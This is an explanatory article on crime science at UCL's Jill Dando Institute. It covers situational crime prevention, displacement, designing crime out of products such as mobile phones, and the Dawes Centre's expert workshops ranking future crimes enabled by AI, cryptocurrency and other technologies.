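# How UCL's Jill Dando Institute applies crime science to emerging technology

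## What is crime science, and how does it expect to prevent crime?

Crime science is the study of how crimes happen and how to prevent them. Criminologists have traditionally asked why some people become offenders, and looked for answers in poverty, upbringing or psychology. Crime scientists instead ask what made a particular burglary or fraud possible where and when it took place, and what change to the building, product or procedure would have stopped it. They draw on psychology, economics, geography, statistics and engineering. Much of their practical work is situational crime prevention, which means reducing a specific kind of crime by changing the setting, product or service in which it occurs.

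The term "crime science" came from the British broadcaster Nick Ross, who presented the BBC programme *Crimewatch*. After his co-presenter Jill Dando was murdered in April 1999, Ross proposed a university institute in her memory, and an appeal raised £1.5 million for it. The Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science opened at University College London (UCL) in April 2001. Times Higher Education's *Director of Jill Dando institute appointed* (2001) named Gloria Laycock, a psychologist who had run police research at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, as its first director. Ross expected businesses to seek the Institute's help in designing "crime-free products", the trade publication IFSEC Global reported. In 2009 UCL added a Department of Security and Crime Science in its engineering faculty. Richard Wortley became director of the Institute and head of the department in August 2010,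 according to *Professor Richard Wortley*, an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy that lists him as director. UCL has since invited applications to head the department, in a *Recruitment Information Pack* that cites university rules for 2024-25. Work on new technology belongs mainly to the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, which Shane Johnson has directed since 2016.

### Opportunity as a cause of crime

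Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the routine activity approach in a 1979 article on American crime trends. They argued that a direct predatory crime, such as a mugging, requires a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian (anyone able to protect the target) present.

This idea helps explain crime trends, though it is close to a truism when stated so simply. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter sympathetic to the approach, applies it to crime in western countries after the Second World War. Factories produced more desirable goods that were easy to carry off and resell. More women took paid work and families became smaller, so fewer people were at home to watch over their property. Together, these changes gave offenders more to steal and left fewer people to stop them, without anyone needing to become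 more inclined to commit crime.

Later writers adjusted the three conditions. A guardian may need only to be credible, since a dummy camera can put people off for a while. Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley added that offenders also need the means to commit the crime, such as a ladder, a weapon or a skill. On this view, a new product can be both a target and a means of crime. The car gave thieves something to steal and helped people commit many other offences.

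The rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s, concerns how offenders decide whether to commit a crime. It assumes that they take some account of effort, risk and likely reward, though they may not consider every option and may want excitement as much as money. Situational measures can therefore prevent some crimes by making them slightly more trouble, even though few measures make a crime impossible. A thief who thought a theft barely worth the trouble will give it up, while a more determined one will carry on.

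Cornish later added the crime script, the sequence of steps that an offence requires. His example was taking a car for a joyride. The offender has to gather tools, get into the car park, loiter without attracting notice, pick a car, approach it, break in, take it, reverse out and leave. The plan can fail at any step, perhaps because the driver comes back or someone has locked the gates for the night. Each step is therefore a point where someone could intervene to prevent the crime.

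An offender's beliefs about risk may matter more than the actual risk. Before she came to the Institute, Laycock studied a scheme in three South Wales villages that encouraged householders to put identifying marks on their property. She concluded that the publicity had reduced burglary, not the marking itself. Police went from door to door, the media covered the scheme, and local burglars became convinced that it worked, although their actual risk had not increased. But *Situational measures and mechanisms* notes that cameras in car parks seem to have only short-lived effects where they create an impression of risk without any real risk.

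### Clarke's definition and the five strategies

Clarke, the main architect of situational crime prevention, defined it in 1997 as measures that reduce opportunities for crime. By his definition, the measures target one highly specific form of crime, alter the immediate surroundings as systematically and lastingly as possible, and make the crime look harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

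Outsiders tend to miss how specific a problem must be for crime science to address it. Shop theft is too broad to design against, but the theft of armfuls of expensive clothes from a rack is not. A shop can hang alternate hangers in opposite directions so that a thief can't grab a whole row at once. This wouldn't stop someone from pocketing a lipstick, which needs a separate analysis.

By 2003 Cornish and Clarke had sorted the available measures into 25 techniques under five strategies.

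| Strategy | Everyday example | What changes for the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | An entry phone on a block of flats | Getting in takes more work |
| Raise the risk | Better street lighting | Passers-by are more likely to notice |
| Cut the reward | A shop tag that stains the garment if a thief removes it | The stolen goods lose their value |
| Cut provocation | An orderly, fair queue for taxis late at night | There is less frustration to turn into a fight |
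| Remove excuses | A roadside sign that flashes the speed limit | It is harder to speed without thinking about it |

Effort, risk and reward fit the rational choice perspective well. Provocation and excuses were added to the scheme later and fit less well. Cornish and Clarke treat them as further things an offender weighs, because breaking a rule is uncomfortable just after a reminder of it, and hitting someone is less satisfying without a grievance. Wortley and Tilley, who both later worked at UCL, held that moral and emotional prompts also influence behaviour directly, alongside any calculation. The disagreement has some practical importance because a designer who considers only locks and penalties will overlook measures such as managing the taxi queue.

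### The Institute's theory of change

A theory of change describes the steps by which an organisation expects its work to have an effect. The Institute's can be pieced together from several texts, mainly *Situational crime prevention policy and practice*, a case study that UCL submitted to a national assessment of research. The theory follows the stages that Clarke set out for situational prevention. Researchers diagnose a specific crime, find the opportunity that allows it, and change the setting. Then they evaluate the change and pass the result to whoever can act on it.

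Work on bicycle theft shows the whole sequence. In 2005 and 2006 Johnson and designers from Central Saint Martins, a London art college, looked at bicycles parked in the street and found that owners had locked 70% of them inadequately. Part of the trouble was the ordinary n-shaped stand, which did not encourage people to secure the frame and both wheels, so the designers produced an M-shaped stand that did. In 2007 the team made 2,268 observations and found that people locked bicycles significantly better at the new stand than at n-shaped stands or other prototypes. A manufacturer then installed 1,202 of the new stands between 2008 and 2013. Johnson and colleagues also wrote a guide to bicycle theft for American police, and Transport for London used it as the starting point for its own project. The agency reported 1,253 fewer cycle thefts in 2010/11, a fall of 5.4%.

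The evidence is firmer at the start of this sequence than at the end. The observations measured how people locked their bicycles, not theft itself. The London figure does concern theft, but it covers a city-wide project with several partners in a single year, and UCL gives no comparison with places that had no project. Better locking very probably prevents some thefts, but we can't tell how many from these numbers.

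The last link, passing results on, has become a line of research in itself. UCL's later case study, *Reducing crime through the development and advancement of evidence-based policing*, describes EMMIE, a framework that Johnson, Tilley and Kate Bowers devised for judging evidence about a preventive measure. The letters stand for effects, mechanisms, moderators (the conditions under which the measure works), implementation and economics. Staff used it to appraise 70 systematic reviews, and in 2015 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, put the results online as the Crime Reduction Toolkit. A police force or council can look up what a measure did elsewhere, why it worked and what it cost.

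The same case study reports large falls in crime, including 24% in West Yorkshire and 23% for robbery in the treated parts of Montevideo. These came from sending police patrols to the streets where analysts had found the most risk. The results suggest that the Institute is good at diagnosing crime problems, but they provide little evidence about redesigning products.

Two features of the chain matter a good deal for new technology. It begins with data on crimes that have already happened, and the Institute cannot complete it alone, because a council buys the bicycle stands and a manufacturer decides how to build a phone.

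### How strong is the evidence that opportunity matters?

The best-known evidence concerns suicide. Between 1958 and 1977, the household gas supply in England and Wales changed from toxic coal gas to non-toxic natural gas. In a 1988 study, Clarke and Pat Mayhew, a fellow Home Office researcher, found that suicides involving gas fell over those years and that total suicides also showed a large and sustained fall. In Birmingham, suicides involving gas dropped from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, which accounted for almost all of the decline in the city's suicide rate. Some people may have turned to other means, which remained available throughout, but the totals strongly suggest that many did not.

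Clarke and Mayhew concluded that if removing one opportunity can change the outcome of a decision as grave as suicide, it should have at least as much effect on crime, where motives are shallower. The gas figures are unusually strong evidence that opportunity shapes behaviour, because nobody changed the supply to prevent suicide and the change reached the whole population. They are weaker evidence about crime, because a suicidal crisis may pass, whereas someone who steals for a living will soon want money again and has good reason to look for another target.

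Direct evidence on crime already existed on a smaller scale. *Crime as Opportunity*, the 1976 Home Office study by Mayhew and colleagues that first laid out the approach, examined vandalism on Manchester buses. On buses without a conductor, the upper deck had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower deck, where the driver sat. Differences between the passengers on the two decks could not explain a gap that large.

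### Does blocked crime simply move elsewhere?

*Crime as Opportunity* also reported an awkward result about steering column locks, which every new car in England had from January 1971. In the study's London figures, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed, from 917 to 918.

The most common objection to situational prevention is that an offender who is blocked from one crime will commit another, which is called displacement. The offender may choose a different place, time or target, or switch to a different method or type of offence. A different offender may also take up the opportunity. The car figures fit this objection almost perfectly, although two years of data cannot show how many older cars thieves would have taken without the locks. The figures also show the drawback of protecting only new products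 while millions of old ones stay in use.

One case proves little either way. The fullest evidence comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, in which Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational projects that had looked for displacement or allowed a reader to look for it. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations from these evaluations. A "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell beyond the reach of the measure, appeared in 27%. At the University of Surrey, for example, cameras covered three car parks, and crime also fell in a fourth nearby. Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement to other places with the direct effect in 13 of the studies. Where crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

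The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of blocked crime that reappears. It still rules out the strong form of the objection, that displacement is inevitable and cancels the gain. A weaker objection remains, that evaluations may miss some displaced crime. Evaluators look in nearby streets and among similar offences, because those are the likeliest next choices and the only ones they can measure well. If a frustrated car thief takes up benefit fraud in another city, no evaluation will detect it. Bowers was also on the staff at UCL, so the review did not come from outside the field.

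Who suffers the displaced crime also matters. When well-off households buy better locks and alarms, they may push burglars towards poorer neighbours. *Situational measures and mechanisms* argues that public money should go to the places with the most crime, partly because any displacement would then be from poorer households towards better-off ones.

### The objection from social causes

Many criminologists object more fundamentally that crime science doesn't address the causes of crime. They argue that some people turn to crime after growing up neglected or poor, and that measures such as better bicycle stands do nothing about neglect or poverty.

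Defenders of the approach reply that opportunity is itself one of the causes of crime. Felson and Clarke cite a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren the chance to cheat in tests, lie about it and steal, and found that few resisted. If easy opportunities draw in people with no particular leaning towards crime, removing those opportunities reduces the number of offenders as well as offences. Defenders also argue that social and psychological causes are very hard to remove, and that success, where it comes, takes years. A situational measure can work within months, and by one count, such measures had prevented crime in more than 200 studies by 2008.

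Both replies show that a society can reduce crime without first ending poverty, a claim that was once controversial. Poverty may still matter, and *Situational measures and mechanisms* does not claim otherwise; it presents the approach as one form of prevention among several. The critics are right that measures such as locks do not help the would-be offenders they keep out.

When a security measure blocks a crime but leaves the motive, offenders keep looking for a way round it. Ekblom has described the result as an arms race between offenders and the people who design against them. Car thieves, for example, learned to defeat the steering column lock, but they have had much more trouble with the electronic immobiliser that came later.

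## Why act before a new technology spreads?

From the late 1990s, a small group of British researchers argued that designers should move first in any arms race with offenders. They wanted designers to work out how criminals might exploit a new product before it went on sale, and to change it while that was still easy.

The institute's argument for acting early has four premises. New products create opportunities for crime, and the people who design them rarely think about crime. Offenders find these opportunities faster than governments can legislate, and retrofitted security works less well than security built in from the start. If all four premises are true, the time to look for criminal uses is the design stage.

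Ken Pease, a criminologist at the University of Huddersfield, used the term "crime harvest" for the wave of offending that follows when a firm launches a product without considering crime. Offenders exploit the product in large numbers, and only then does the firm start adding security.

### Where the argument came from

Most of the people who developed the argument for acting early worked for the Home Office or close to it. Ekblom was a Home Office researcher when he set it out for designers in *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), where he thanked Pease, Laycock and Tilley for their help. At the time, Pease chaired a working group on future technology for the Home Office's Crime Prevention Agency.

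In April 1999 the government set up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel, part of its Foresight programme on science and technology, to look up to 20 years ahead. The panel's *Turning the Corner* (2000) drew on five task forces from business, universities, the police, government and the voluntary sector. The panel expected technology to let one person do far more damage, electronic crime to grow, and proof of identity to become central to prevention. The trade magazine Building reported that the panel recommended manufacturers "crime-proof" all new products. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, the panel then sponsored research on a crime-proofing code for manufacturers and on the incentives they would need to adopt one.

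Pease made the case to designers in *Cracking crime through design* (Design Council, 2001). He proposed changing the things people buy and use, which would avoid the old debate over whether to punish or reform offenders. In his article *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001/02), Ekblom extended the argument from products to housing policy, welfare benefits and new laws.

### New products and new crimes

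Ekblom's examples are mostly everyday ones. In one, a borough issues wheelie bins, and burglars climb on them to get over garden walls, then hide the loot in them until they can safely collect it. In another, a mail-order company sells the Gator Grip, a spanner that fits any bolt, and thieves can now undo the odd-shaped bolts that protected fittings in public buildings.

Such cases are easy to find, but Ekblom chose them because crime followed. He did not count the new products that criminals ignored, so designers can't use his examples to estimate how likely a crime harvest is. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) at the Dawes Centre accept part of this point in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*. They distinguish an opportunity from a crime, since offenders may lack the tools to exploit an opportunity or never hear of it.

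The same paper proposes that completely new types of crime are very rare. Stealing a car by intercepting the signal from its key, for example, is still car theft. This strengthens the case for looking ahead, because designers can start from offences that researchers already understand.

### Designers' neglect of crime

Ekblom complained in 1997 that firms either ignored crime or worked from amateur ideas about criminals. When they did consider security, they often added it after settling everything else. *Designing-out crime* (2002), in *Security Journal*, likewise described crime as getting little attention from designers. Elgabry, Nesbeth and colleagues, including Ekblom, made a similar complaint in *BAKE* (2025) about medical devices that patients swallow.

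These judgements come from people who want designers to change, and there are exceptions. Ekblom himself notes that telephone selling was slow to take off because businesses were waiting for credible protection against crime. Firms may readily think about crime when they expect to lose money from it.

### Offenders and legislators

In *Facing the Future of Crime*, Bowers and Johnson write that offenders exploit opportunities considerably faster than governments can pass laws. They give the example of smart speakers and doorbells, for which Britain introduced security legislation only in 2023. They argue that such laws would ideally come before the products.

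Car theft shows how offenders adapt. Electronic immobilisers made it hard to drive a car away without its key, so thieves fished keys through letterboxes with a hook or magnet on a pole. When carmakers introduced keyless entry, thieves used relay devices to pick up the signal from a key inside the house. Hammocks and colleagues describe these devices as easy to get and use, which means one skilled inventor can equip many unskilled thieves.

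It is unclear how typical this is. Ekblom conceded in 1997 that researchers knew little about how offenders develop methods and pass them on. He also cited interviews with burglars in St Louis, many of whom acted on impulse because they needed money at once. Slow legislation is also as much a reason for better laws as for earlier design. Ekblom favoured standards that specify a result, such as requiring a lock to resist expert picking for 20 minutes. Such standards let makers change the lock as thieves improve.

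### Retrofits

Ekblom wrote that retrofits are "never as efficient" as security designed in from the start. He gave reasons but no measured comparison. Earlier decisions limit what a designer can add later, and unprotected products stay in use, as cars without steering locks did. It took about ten years to replace half of Britain's cars.

But some retrofits have worked very well. In the 1990s American criminals used scanners to capture the identifying numbers that mobile phones broadcast, then programmed them into other phones to make free calls. By 1995 the fraud was costing the industry about $800 million a year, according to *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001). Technical fixes had almost eliminated it by the end of the decade, with little sign that criminals had switched to other phone fraud. Household security is another example. *Domestic burglary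 drop and the security hypothesis* (2017) identifies better household security as a major cause of the fall in burglary in England and Wales between 1991 and 2011/12. Most of those homes were already standing in 1991, so owners must have added much of the security later.

The case for acting early is strongest for products that last for years and are hard to alter, because retrofitting them is a poor option. Retrofitting can succeed where a company controls the network or can update the product, though victims still bear the losses until the fix arrives.

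### How to "think thief"

Ekblom advised designers to "think thief". Designers normally ask how a customer will use a product, and they should also ask how someone could steal it, damage it or use it to commit a crime. A firm might attack its own prototype or hire a retired offender to look for weaknesses.

To make this less haphazard, Ekblom built a framework called the Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity. It expands Cohen and Felson's three conditions for a crime into eleven immediate causes. Remote causes, such as a bad childhood or a rise in the price of car parts, can produce a crime only through the immediate ones. In *Future Imperfect* he turned the causes into questions about any new development.

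| Side | Immediate cause | Question about the new product |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | Predisposition to crime | Will it encourage attitudes or habits that lead to crime? |
| Offender | Lack of resources to avoid crime | Will it deprive people of skills such as calming an argument? |
| Offender | Readiness to offend | Will it add to stress, frustration or money troubles? |
| Offender | Resources for crime | Will it supply tools, knowledge or criminal contacts? |
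| Offender | Decision to offend | Will it make crime look easy, safe or rewarding? |
| Offender | Presence at the scene | Will it bring offenders to places where they can offend? |
| Situation | Target | Will it create or expose something worth attacking? |
| Situation | Enclosure | Will it make a building, safe or firewall easier to enter? |
| Situation | Wider environment | Will it make hiding easier or pursuit harder? |
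| Situation | Crime promoters | Will it encourage people who help crime along, such as buyers of stolen goods? |
| Situation | Crime preventers | Will it discourage or weaken people who could intervene? |

Asking how a mobile phone could affect crime quickly brings up several possibilities. Thieves can target the handset when its owner carries it through the street. Drug dealers can use it to arrange sales at less risk. Second-hand dealers who don't ask where a handset came from promote theft, while a network that refuses to connect stolen handsets helps prevent it. But these questions don't show a designer which possibilities are likely enough to spend money on.

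In 1999, Clarke offered a narrower test for theft. Thieves favour goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to sell on), or CRAVED for short. A mobile phone has all six qualities, but customers want most of them too, including portability. A designer has the most freedom over disposability, and can reduce it by making a stolen phone useless to anyone else.

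### The mobile phone, from launch to lock

Britain's first mobile networks opened in 1985. By 1997, Ekblom was describing theft rates for the phones as extremely high and wondering whether digital cameras would be next. According to *Mobile phones* (Hansard, 2002), phones featured in 12% of robberies in London in 1998–99 and 36% in 2000–01. The share in the West Midlands rose from 7% to 24%. The Home Office's best estimate, also given in Hansard, was that 710,000 phones were stolen across the UK in 2000–01, including unreported thefts.

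The main remedy was blacklisting. Each handset sends the network a 15-digit serial number when its owner switches it on, and the network can refuse to connect a number on a list of stolen phones. Networks have been able to share their lists through an international database since 1996. According to Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, this did not end phone theft because thieves could sell phones for use on networks outside the database, or reprogram them with a new serial number. By 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to the database, and another 16 had connected some.

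Britain banned reprogramming phones in 2002, but a 2008 study that Farrell cites estimated that at least 5% of phones in use in the UK had altered numbers. In 2006 the British networks promised to block at least 80% of stolen handsets and share the details within 48 hours. Even so, about 750,000 people in England and Wales had a phone stolen in 2012/13, according to the Home Office summary quoted in Calvin's *Reducing mobile phone theft and improving security* (2014).

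In September 2013, manufacturers began introducing locks that tie a phone to its owner's account. Apple's came with iOS 7, a software update that people could install on phones they already had. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a unit of the British government, found that phone theft fell after the locks arrived. The timing is consistent with the locks reducing theft, but crime in general was also falling, so they may not explain the whole drop. The finding also covers only the period soon after the locks were introduced, so it doesn't show how much phone theft there is now.

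The phone is a good example of a crime harvest but a less clear-cut example of the case for early design. Ekblom saw the problem 16 years before the locks appeared, and early action could have spared many victims. A designer in 1985 could not have built a lock that relies on an online account, but might have been able to make the identifying numbers harder to copy or change. The better protection, when it came, was partly a retrofit. In his 1997 paper, Ekblom had advised designers to expect failure and leave room for later upgrades, with software as the model.

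### What early security costs, and who pays

Some predicted crimes will never happen, and the money spent on preventing them will be wasted. Ekblom acknowledged in *Future Imperfect* that both false alarms and being caught unawares can be costly. Early security is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss from waiting. If a crime wave and the later repairs would cost £100 million, and the chance of the wave is one in ten, it makes sense to spend up to £10 million on preventing it. In practice, nobody knows the probability. Hammocks and colleagues recommend designing out opportunities for crime even though offenders may never exploit them, which is sensible only when the fix is cheap.

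Security can also spoil a useful product. Ekblom described the old counter shop, small and well staffed, as nearly perfect at preventing theft. Supermarkets replaced it and gave thieves far more opportunity, but they sold so much that their owners could bear the losses for some time. A rule requiring supermarkets to be as secure as counter shops might have prevented a great deal of theft by keeping supermarkets from opening at all. For the same reason, Ekblom warned against over-engineering products to stop professionals when most of the likely offenders are amateurs.

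Forecasters are better at predicting broad trends than particular surprises. The Foresight panel was right that electronic crime would grow. Johnson's 2024 paper, *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, cites survey estimates that online fraud and related offences are as numerous in the UK as traditional crimes. But Ekblom admitted that projections of past trends miss sudden developments, including most of his own examples, such as the Gator Grip. He hoped that thinking like a thief would help predict more of them, but offered no test of this. Hammocks and colleagues expect that offenders choosing to move into a related kind of crime will be among the hardest changes to foresee. They give the example of robbers who threaten cryptocurrency owners in person, which gets around strong digital security without technical skill.

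The most serious gap in the argument for acting early is that even a correct forecast may change nothing, because the firm that could act on it seldom loses money from the crime. American phone companies lost their own money to cloned phones, and they fixed the problem within a few years. But when a thief takes a handset, the owner bears the loss and the manufacturer may sell a replacement. Ekblom recognised that designers and their clients needed a motive to prevent crime, but in 1997 he set the question aside as a wholly different kind of question.

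Telling customers which products thieves prefer can give manufacturers a motive to improve security. In *Phone Theft Index*, Mailley, Garcia and Whitehead (2008) ranked phone models using more than 200,000 recorded crimes from 2004 and 2005. In 2014 the Home Office and the Behavioural Insights Team published a more refined measure, the Mobile Phone Theft Ratio. It divides a model's share of thefts that look deliberate, such as snatches, by its share of thefts that look incidental, such as phones taken during a burglary (Home Office, 2014). A high ratio suggests that thieves seek the model out. According to *Stop thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2014), the hope was that informed buyers would push manufacturers to compete on security, as they had with cars. However, these rankings require data on past thefts, so they cannot influence a product before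 launch.

Ekblom's largest concession was that every preventive measure is certain to become obsolete eventually. In his view, good early design gains time, and somebody has to keep looking ahead.

### The Dawes Centre for Future Crime

Ekblom ended *Future Imperfect* by calling for a permanent, systematic capacity to anticipate crime. The government did not sustain one on the scale he wanted. Official support for designing crime out of products faded after the government's Crime Reduction Programme ended in 2003, although Ekblom, within the Home Office, continued to scan for new threats. In *How to police the future*, Ekblom (2005) described recruiting scientists as "scouts" who would report criminal uses of discoveries in their own fields.

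By then Laycock was running the Institute at UCL, where Tilley also came to work. Ekblom went to the University of the Arts London, where he led a project with the Institute on products to stop thieves taking customers' bags in bars. By 2023 he was also a visiting professor in UCL's crime science department.

The Dawes Trust, a charity devoted to fighting crime, funded a permanent centre. In 2016 it gave the Institute £3.7 million for what Nick Ross' *Crime Science* calls the world's first professorship of future crime, a post held by Johnson, the Dawes Centre's director. The trust planned to spend the last of its funds by the end of 2026, according to Russell Webster, whom its trustees commissioned to review its work.

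Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, says the Centre's job is to spot openings that changes in technology, society or the environment could give offenders, and to study how to deal with them. This is broader than Pease's concern with products, since a pandemic or climate change can create opportunities that no designer intended. It also commits the Centre to studying crimes that may have no police records, victims or known offenders.

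## How does the Institute identify crimes that have not happened yet?

Without police records to work from, the Dawes Centre relies mainly on published speculation and expert opinion. In a typical study, researchers first search the literature for crimes that a technology might make possible. They then bring together police officers, officials, academics and people from industry, often for a two-day workshop that the Centre calls a "sandpit". The experts add crimes that the researchers missed and rate the whole list, usually for how harmful each crime would be and how easy it would be to commit or stop. Afterwards the researchers publish a paper and sometimes a short briefing for policymakers.

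The literature search often turns up little solid research. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2020) began with 794 articles that might be relevant to crimes involving engineered organisms. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a later review, reports that only 15 were relevant and lists the eight types of crime they yielded. One is genetic blackmail, in which an offender uses someone's DNA information for extortion. A search also finds only crimes that somebody has already imagined and written about, so the researchers need experts as well.

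### The 2019 workshop on AI

The Centre's 2020 AI study shows the method in detail. Its organisers collected examples of crimes involving AI from academic papers and the news, and from fiction, which they treated as a guide to current anxieties. In February 2019 they held a two-day workshop for 31 delegates, 14 from universities, seven from private companies and ten from public bodies such as the police and the Home Office. Most were based in Britain. The organisers asked them to look up to 15 years ahead and to include harmful acts that were still legal, since the law could change.

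The delegates worked in small groups that mixed people from the three sectors. Each group wrote possible crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on four paper grids, one for each rating:

- **Harm** meant damage to victims or to society, including terror and loss of trust in public institutions.
- **Profit** meant how far the crime would achieve the offender's aim, which might be money, terror or the ruin of someone's reputation.
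- **Achievability** meant how feasible the crime would be, given the technology, data and engineering it required.
- **Defeatability** meant how hard the crime would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score meant that it was hard to stop.

Groups had to judge each rating separately. When they rated harm, for example, they assumed that the crime would succeed, however unlikely that was.

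The grids came from a simplified form of Q-sort, a ranking method that limits the number of extreme ratings. Each grid had 16 places in seven columns, with room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. The columns for the most and least harmful crimes held only one note each. The groups therefore had to decide which crimes stood out, but didn't have to argue about the exact order in the middle. The ratings were also relative, so one crime would have been rated the most harmful even if all of them had been trivial.

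After the workshop, the organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the results across the six groups. They then rescaled each rating so that the average crime scored zero and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was one. They reported 18 rated crimes but published descriptions of 20.

### How the score works

The organisers combined the four ratings into one score:

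score = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents the likelihood that offenders could carry out the crime successfully, and the second represents its impact. The score is the smaller of the two.

Suppose crime A has an achievability of 0.9 and a defeatability of 0.6, which add up to 1.5. Its harm is 0.2 and its profit 0.4, which add up to 0.6. Its score is the smaller sum, 0.6. Crime B would do far more damage, with a harm of 1.4 and a profit of 1.1, which add up to 2.5. But it would be difficult to carry out. Its achievability is −1.1 and its defeatability 0.6, so it scores −0.5. Crime B therefore ranks below crime A, and would still do so if its harm were ten times as great.

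The formula finds crimes that are both likely and damaging, as the organisers wanted. It is better suited to a police force choosing what to prepare for first than to someone responsible for preventing disasters. Disaster prevention usually relies on expected loss, which multiplies probability by the size of the loss, so a rare catastrophe can still rank near the top.

The choice of which ratings to add together is also debatable. Within each sum, a high rating can offset a low one, so a crime that hardly anyone could commit may still seem fairly likely if it would be very hard to stop. Profit counts towards impact, but the rational choice perspective suggests that a larger reward makes a crime more likely by attracting more offenders.

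### The six crimes of most concern

The organisers sorted the scores into eight levels, because finer distinctions would have suggested more precision than the data supported. Six crimes ranked as high concerns, with impersonation first.

| Crime | What raised the rating | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | People trust what they see and hear, and fakes can spread by many routes | Individuals are easier to cheat than institutions, which limits the profit |
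| Driverless vehicles as weapons | One attacker could use many vehicles | Existing barriers and traffic restrictions would also work against them |
| Tailored phishing (deceptive messages adapted to each victim) | AI could personalise messages on a large scale | Harm was only slightly above average |
| Disruption of AI-controlled systems | Power, traffic or food supplies could fail | Attackers would need detailed knowledge of the system |
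| Large-scale blackmail | A few payments could make it worthwhile, and victims are reluctant to come forward | It would take a great deal of data and several AI techniques |
| AI-written fake news | It could influence votes and crowd out real news | It is hard to make money from |

The organisers suspected that the only effective defence against impersonation might be for people to stop trusting recordings. That would also do harm, because it would make genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

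The organisers acknowledged the exercise's weaknesses. Some crimes were much broader than others, and the ratings did not mean the same thing for all of them. The "profit" of a terrorist attack, for instance, has little in common with the profit of embezzlement. Nobody knew how much weight to give each of the four ratings, so the organisers called the combined score only broadly indicative. They also kept no systematic record of the discussions, and the reasons they published for the ratings are their own impressions.

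The organisers acknowledged that current news also influenced the delegates. Election interference and disinformation were prominent worries at the time. During the workshop, a news story appeared about a text generator whose creators thought it might be too dangerous to release. The organisers cited it in support of the high achievability rating for fake news.

Delegates discussed countermeasures when judging how hard a crime would be to stop, but devising them was not a goal of the workshop. The study therefore covers only the first half of the Institute's theory of change. It identifies possible crimes and some of the opportunities behind them, but nobody changed a product or tested a remedy. The organisers suggested that the best targets for prevention were probably crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Most of their top concerns were both harmful and hard to defeat,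 so the ranking isn't a list of what to tackle first.

### How well has the ranking held up?

The 15-year period runs until 2034, so it is too early to judge the predictions fully. Fraud has so far developed much as the delegates expected. In 2019 software could already produce a convincing fake of someone following a fixed script, and the organisers expected interactive fakes to follow. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues.

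The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published more general evidence in Burton's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025). According to Seldon's *UK Law Enforcement Inadequately Equipped to Tackle AI-Enabled Crime, Report Says*, the Turing Institute found that AI-enabled crime was at an early stage but accelerating, particularly in financial fraud, phishing and child sexual abuse material. Fraud and phishing fit the delegates' top six well, but their growth doesn't show that the delegates ranked them in the right order.

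The study's categories do not include sexual abuse imagery made with AI, which is a serious omission. *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, by Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, cites a 1995 forecasting study in which a panel of experts had already predicted computer-generated sexual abuse material.

The gap may have arisen partly because the delegates tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many. AI-assisted stalking ended up in the lowest band partly because each offence has a single victim. The harm to each child in abuse imagery is severe, and AI lets one offender produce images of many children, so abuse imagery doesn't fit this division.

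The study also seems to have underrated cyberattacks in which AI probes many systems for weaknesses at once. Delegates thought these attacks harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out, and the study ranked them as a medium concern. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Criminals can use the same methods.

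Forgery came last in the ranking. The delegates' reasoning is still sound for paintings, because imitating an artist's style on a screen is very different from making an object that would fool an auction house. But the category also included music, where the low rating is much less convincing because a forged recording needs no physical object.

The high rating for driverless vehicles was questionable even in 2019. The organisers pointed out that an attacker would have to override the vehicle's safety systems, which takes more skill and organisation than driving an ordinary car. Delegates still rated these attacks as highly achievable. They met after a series of vehicle attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York, which may have made the threat seem closer than it was. An attacker can already drive an ordinary vehicle, so driverless technology would most help someone who wanted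 to use several vehicles at once or stay away from the scene.

### Other technologies and other panels

The Centre's researchers have used similar methods for several other technologies. Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, studied digital money. Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2022), in *The Future of Biotechnology Crime*, returned to biology, this time using expert panels. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues looked at the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots* covers robots that move and interact with people.

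| Technology | Experts | Method | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 27 people from finance, technology, policing and universities | Workshop in June 2019, with ratings from 1 to 7 | Ransomware and pump-and-dump schemes |
| Biotechnology | Security professionals and "biohackers" | Three rounds of anonymous consultation | Attacks on the computer systems of hospitals and medical devices |
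| Metaverse | 27 people, mostly European, then 31 people, nearly all police | Two workshops in autumn 2022, with ratings from 1 to 10 | Child sexual abuse, harassment and hate crime |
| Social robots | 21 people | Two-day exercise | Fraud, the spread of hate or disinformation, and stalking or coercive control |

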